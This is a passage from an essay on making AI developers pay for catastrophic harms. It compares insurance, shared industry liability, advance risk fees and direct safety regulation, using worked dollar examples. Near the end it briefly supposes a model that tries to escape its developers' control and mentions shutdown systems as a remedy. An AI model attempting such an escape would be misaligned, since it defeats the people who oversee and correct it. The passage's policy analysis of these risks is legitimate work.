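Companies rarely had to report cyberattacks other than thefts of personal data, so insurers didn't know how common the attacks were or what they cost. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers had to double or triple many customers' premiums. They judged customers' security from long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and didn't want to ask for more in case they lost customers. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and customers who improved their security saved little. Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked. Some of the lawyers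 insurers sent to oversee investigations didn't want the findings written down, because victims might use them in court.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still. A company attacked with malicious software may never learn that the attacker used AI to write it. Experts also agree on little about AI safety beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

Trout agrees that much of this happened but thinks cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication. AI insurers could also test a model directly by trying to make it misbehave, which is cheap compared with testing a nuclear reactor. Cyber insurance has also mostly been profitable. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims.

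Insurers' profits are weak evidence that insurance makes customers safer. An insurer can profit by charging enough in total and excluding enough of the worst cases, even if its customers are no safer than before.

Trout's better evidence comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers put the frequency of serious accidents at about one per 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report put it at one per 20,000. Trout considers the insurers' figure right to within a factor of ten. The Three Mile Island accident happened after American reactors had run for very roughly 500 years in total. That fits the insurers' estimate much better, though a single accident can't confirm it. Nuclear insurers also had to understand only one product, which changed slowly.

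Even crude premiums could do some good by discouraging launches. The owners with $150bn at stake would launch a model that earned $1.5bn a year, because it would cost them only $1.41bn. A fixed premium of $120m would raise their cost to $1.53bn and stop the launch, saving society $7.1bn a year. The same premium wouldn't stop the launch of a model that earned $2bn, although the developer should launch that one only if it earned at least $3.3bn.

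Compulsory insurance also depends on liability law, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder owes. The Institute for Law & AI published comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that criticised the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of their risks. A law that made developers harder to sue would reduce their premiums as well as the damages they pay.

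### Making the rest of the industry pay

Friedman would make the other developers pay whatever the responsible one could not. Similarly, when an insurance company fails, American states charge the surviving insurers for some of its unpaid claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated with a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

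Nobody has published a total for what the industry could pay, but a rough one can be worked out from the largest developers' finances. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had a combined $425bn or so in cash in their 2025 accounts. Adding Anthropic's $249bn and the $86bn that SpaceX raised in June brings the total to $760bn. Using the first four companies' net assets instead of their cash raises it to $1.72tn. Neither total includes OpenAI, because its accounts aren't public.

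| Loss | Share the $150bn developer could pay | Share all the cash could pay ($760bn) | Share cash and net assets could pay ($1.72tn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | All | All | All |
| $1tn | 15% | 76% | All |
| $10tn | 1.5% | 7.6% | 17% |

Shared liability would therefore compensate victims of a $1tn disaster far better than any insurance policy on offer, but it would cover a much smaller share of the losses from a $10tn disaster. Losses as large as those in Lloyd's $3.5tn cyberattack scenario or the $16.2tn estimate for COVID-19 would also exceed everything these companies own. Under the earlier probabilities for losses from $10bn to $10tn, the share of losses left unpaid falls from 83% if only the developer pays to 61% if victims can collect all the companies' cash, and to 49% if they can collect the net assets too.

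The larger total is optimistic, because the companies' data centers and their stakes in one another would probably fetch less after a disaster. It also depends on which companies count as frontier developers. Without Microsoft and Amazon, which earn much of their money by renting out computers, the total falls to $965bn, no longer enough to pay for the $1tn disaster.

Making competitors pay the rest of the damages doesn't directly change the incentives of the developer that causes the disaster, because its owners lose their $150bn either way. The extra incentive has to come from the competitors, who would now have $850bn at risk from another developer's mistakes. If they could get this developer to raise its safety spending from $0.41bn to $2.30bn, their own expected payments would fall from about $5.7bn a year to $0.85bn. They would save about $4.8bn, so they could afford to pay for the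 extra $1.9bn of precautions themselves.

The developers might not manage this. Split among six companies, the saving is about $0.8bn each, and each would prefer the other five to do the work. They would also have to inspect competitors that want to keep their methods secret. Friedman suggests that developers might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for keeping AI systems under control, or set up a mutual insurer. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* points out that many large American law firms insure one another through mutuals despite competing fiercely. A statute could exempt such agreements from competition law, though lawmakers would need to prevent developers from using safety as an excuse to shut out smaller rivals.

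It is also hard to decide when the others should start paying. Under Friedman's simplest rule, they pay only once the responsible developer has nothing left. He worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its technology. Alternatively, the others could pay everything above a fixed sum. If that sum were $50bn, the developer's owners would have only $50bn at stake, and on the exponential curve they would stop spending on safety. Friedman would limit this effect by treating the others' payments as loans that the developer must repay.

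### Charging for the risk in advance

Insurance and shared liability both depend on someone having enough money to pay after the disaster. Trout has proposed a government program that would charge developers beforehand, even for harm that nobody could pay for afterwards. To train a model above a certain size, a developer would have to pay a fee based on the risk, and in return the government would cover its liability for disasters.

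Suppose the government charged a fee equal to the chance of the $1tn disaster multiplied by the $850bn that the developer couldn't pay, and the fee responded fully to precautions. The owners would spend $2.30bn on safety, reduce the risk to 0.1% a year and pay a fee of $0.85bn. They would also expect to lose $0.15bn from their own stake, bringing their total to $3.30bn, exactly what the model costs society. They would therefore take the right amount of care and launch only models worth the risk. This result requires their own stake to remain at risk. If the program protected that stake too, the fee would have to cover the whole $1tn.

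Victims would collect from the government, not from a fund built up from the fees. Saving $850bn at $0.85bn a year would take 1,000 years, and Trout would rather spend the money on safety research. The federal government could probably borrow enough for a $1tn disaster, but a $10tn one would cost about a third of a year's American output. After the worst catastrophes the government couldn't pay either, though the fee would still have given developers a reason to prevent them.

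Developers do too little research that competitors can copy, even if they expect to pay for every accident. Paying for research would help with this problem, which liability handles badly. Trout suggests that the government top up developers' contributions with a formula that favors projects several of them support. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers gave $10m each, the total would be $250m, of which the government would pay $200m, while a single developer giving $50m would get no top-up. The scheme would need rules to stop a developer from splitting its contribution among friendly companies to collect a larger top-up.

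The fee would be hard to set. A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and Trout's regular survey of experts would supply the probabilities. The survey's payment scheme, the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards honest answers, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. If experts disagreed about the $1tn disaster as much as the two groups in the adversarial collaboration did about existential catastrophe, a fee of $0.85bn based on the higher estimates would be about $5m based on the lower ones. Experts could also copy one another, so Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and ban participants from surveying experts just before the official survey.

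The fee might not depend on a developer's precautions either. Trout criticises the old nuclear fee for ignoring how safely a plant was run, but he recommends a fee based on the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. His survey would likewise cover the typical model trained with a given amount of computing. Unless the agency adjusted the fee for each developer's safety measures, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one, as it would for insurance priced by revenue.

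The method would work least well for extinction. At the American value per life, even the skeptical group's probability implies expected harm of about $1.8tn a year. No developer could pay a large fraction of that, so the fee would effectively be a ban. The agency would have to choose a lower value for the loss, and that choice would affect the fee more than the experts' estimates would.

### Regulating safety directly

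The government can also tell developers which precautions to take instead of requiring payments. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and how much each system costs to run. The case for regulation gets stronger the more the harm exceeds what injurers can pay, because a safety rule applies before the accident and doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay afterwards.

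The $1tn disaster shows how much difference this makes. The table defines the cost to society as safety spending plus the remaining expected harm, and assumes the regulator can't tell how much spending is best.

| Rule | Safety spending | Yearly chance of disaster | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $1.5tn at stake | $2.30bn | 0.10% | $3.3bn |
| Strict liability, $400bn at stake | $1.39bn | 0.25% | $3.9bn |
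| Strict liability, $150bn at stake | $0.41bn | 0.67% | $7.1bn |
| Regulator requires $1bn | $1bn | 0.37% | $4.7bn |
| Regulator requires $4bn | $4bn | 0.02% | $4.2bn |

The lax regulator requires less than half of the best amount, and the strict one requires nearly twice the best amount. Both do worse than liability for a developer with $400bn at stake but much better for one with $150bn. The lax regulator beats liability once the stake falls below about $270bn, and the strict one once it falls below about $340bn. A regulator can thus make large mistakes and still do better than liability if the developer is poor enough.

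Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and liability deters less when injurers can't pay or can avoid being sued. If the law required $1bn of spending and kept strict liability, the developer with $150bn at stake would spend $1bn, while the one with $1.5tn would still spend $2.30bn. A $4bn requirement would make the richer developer spend another $1.7bn a year to prevent only about $0.8bn of expected harm. This is a reason to set a modest minimum and rely on liability to induce further spending where it can.

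Safety rules don't increase what victims can collect. They could reduce it if lawmakers let developers use compliance as a defense, as the Ohio bill would for developers that pass an inspection.

The main objection to regulation is that regulators may know far less about AI than developers do, whereas liability lets developers choose their own precautions. The table assumes that $1bn of required spending buys $1bn worth of safety, but a developer following the wrong rule could spend the money and reduce the risk very little. Friedman's example is a rule requiring audits only for models above a fixed size, which would soon miss dangerous models if developers learned to make smaller ones as capable.

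Weil therefore rejects the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. He argues that liability has the advantage of dealing directly with the central problem, which is that developers put other people at risk. But he acknowledges that strict liability could drive development out of a country, and that victims in that country might then struggle to collect from a developer with few assets there. Treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's court judgments would help. Regulation can drive developers away too. If a government took over the developers, liability would lose most of its force, because officials respond more to politics than to the threat of paying damages.

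Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators would face many of the same problems as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with compulsory reporting, which California already has, because it gives regulators and insurers the records that cyber insurers lacked. Reporting alone wouldn't make a judgment-proof developer spend more on safety, but regulators could use the records to see where such spending works.

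Regulators need less of this knowledge to write some rules than others. The shutdown system in the earlier example cost $1bn a year and reduced a $1tn loss to $200bn, but owners with $150bn at stake had no reason to buy it. A regulator could see that the system was worth having without knowing the exact chance of a disaster, since it would pay for itself at any chance above 0.125% a year. Inspectors could check that the system existed and test how quickly it worked. It would be much harder to write a rule telling a developer how to train a model that never tries to escape.
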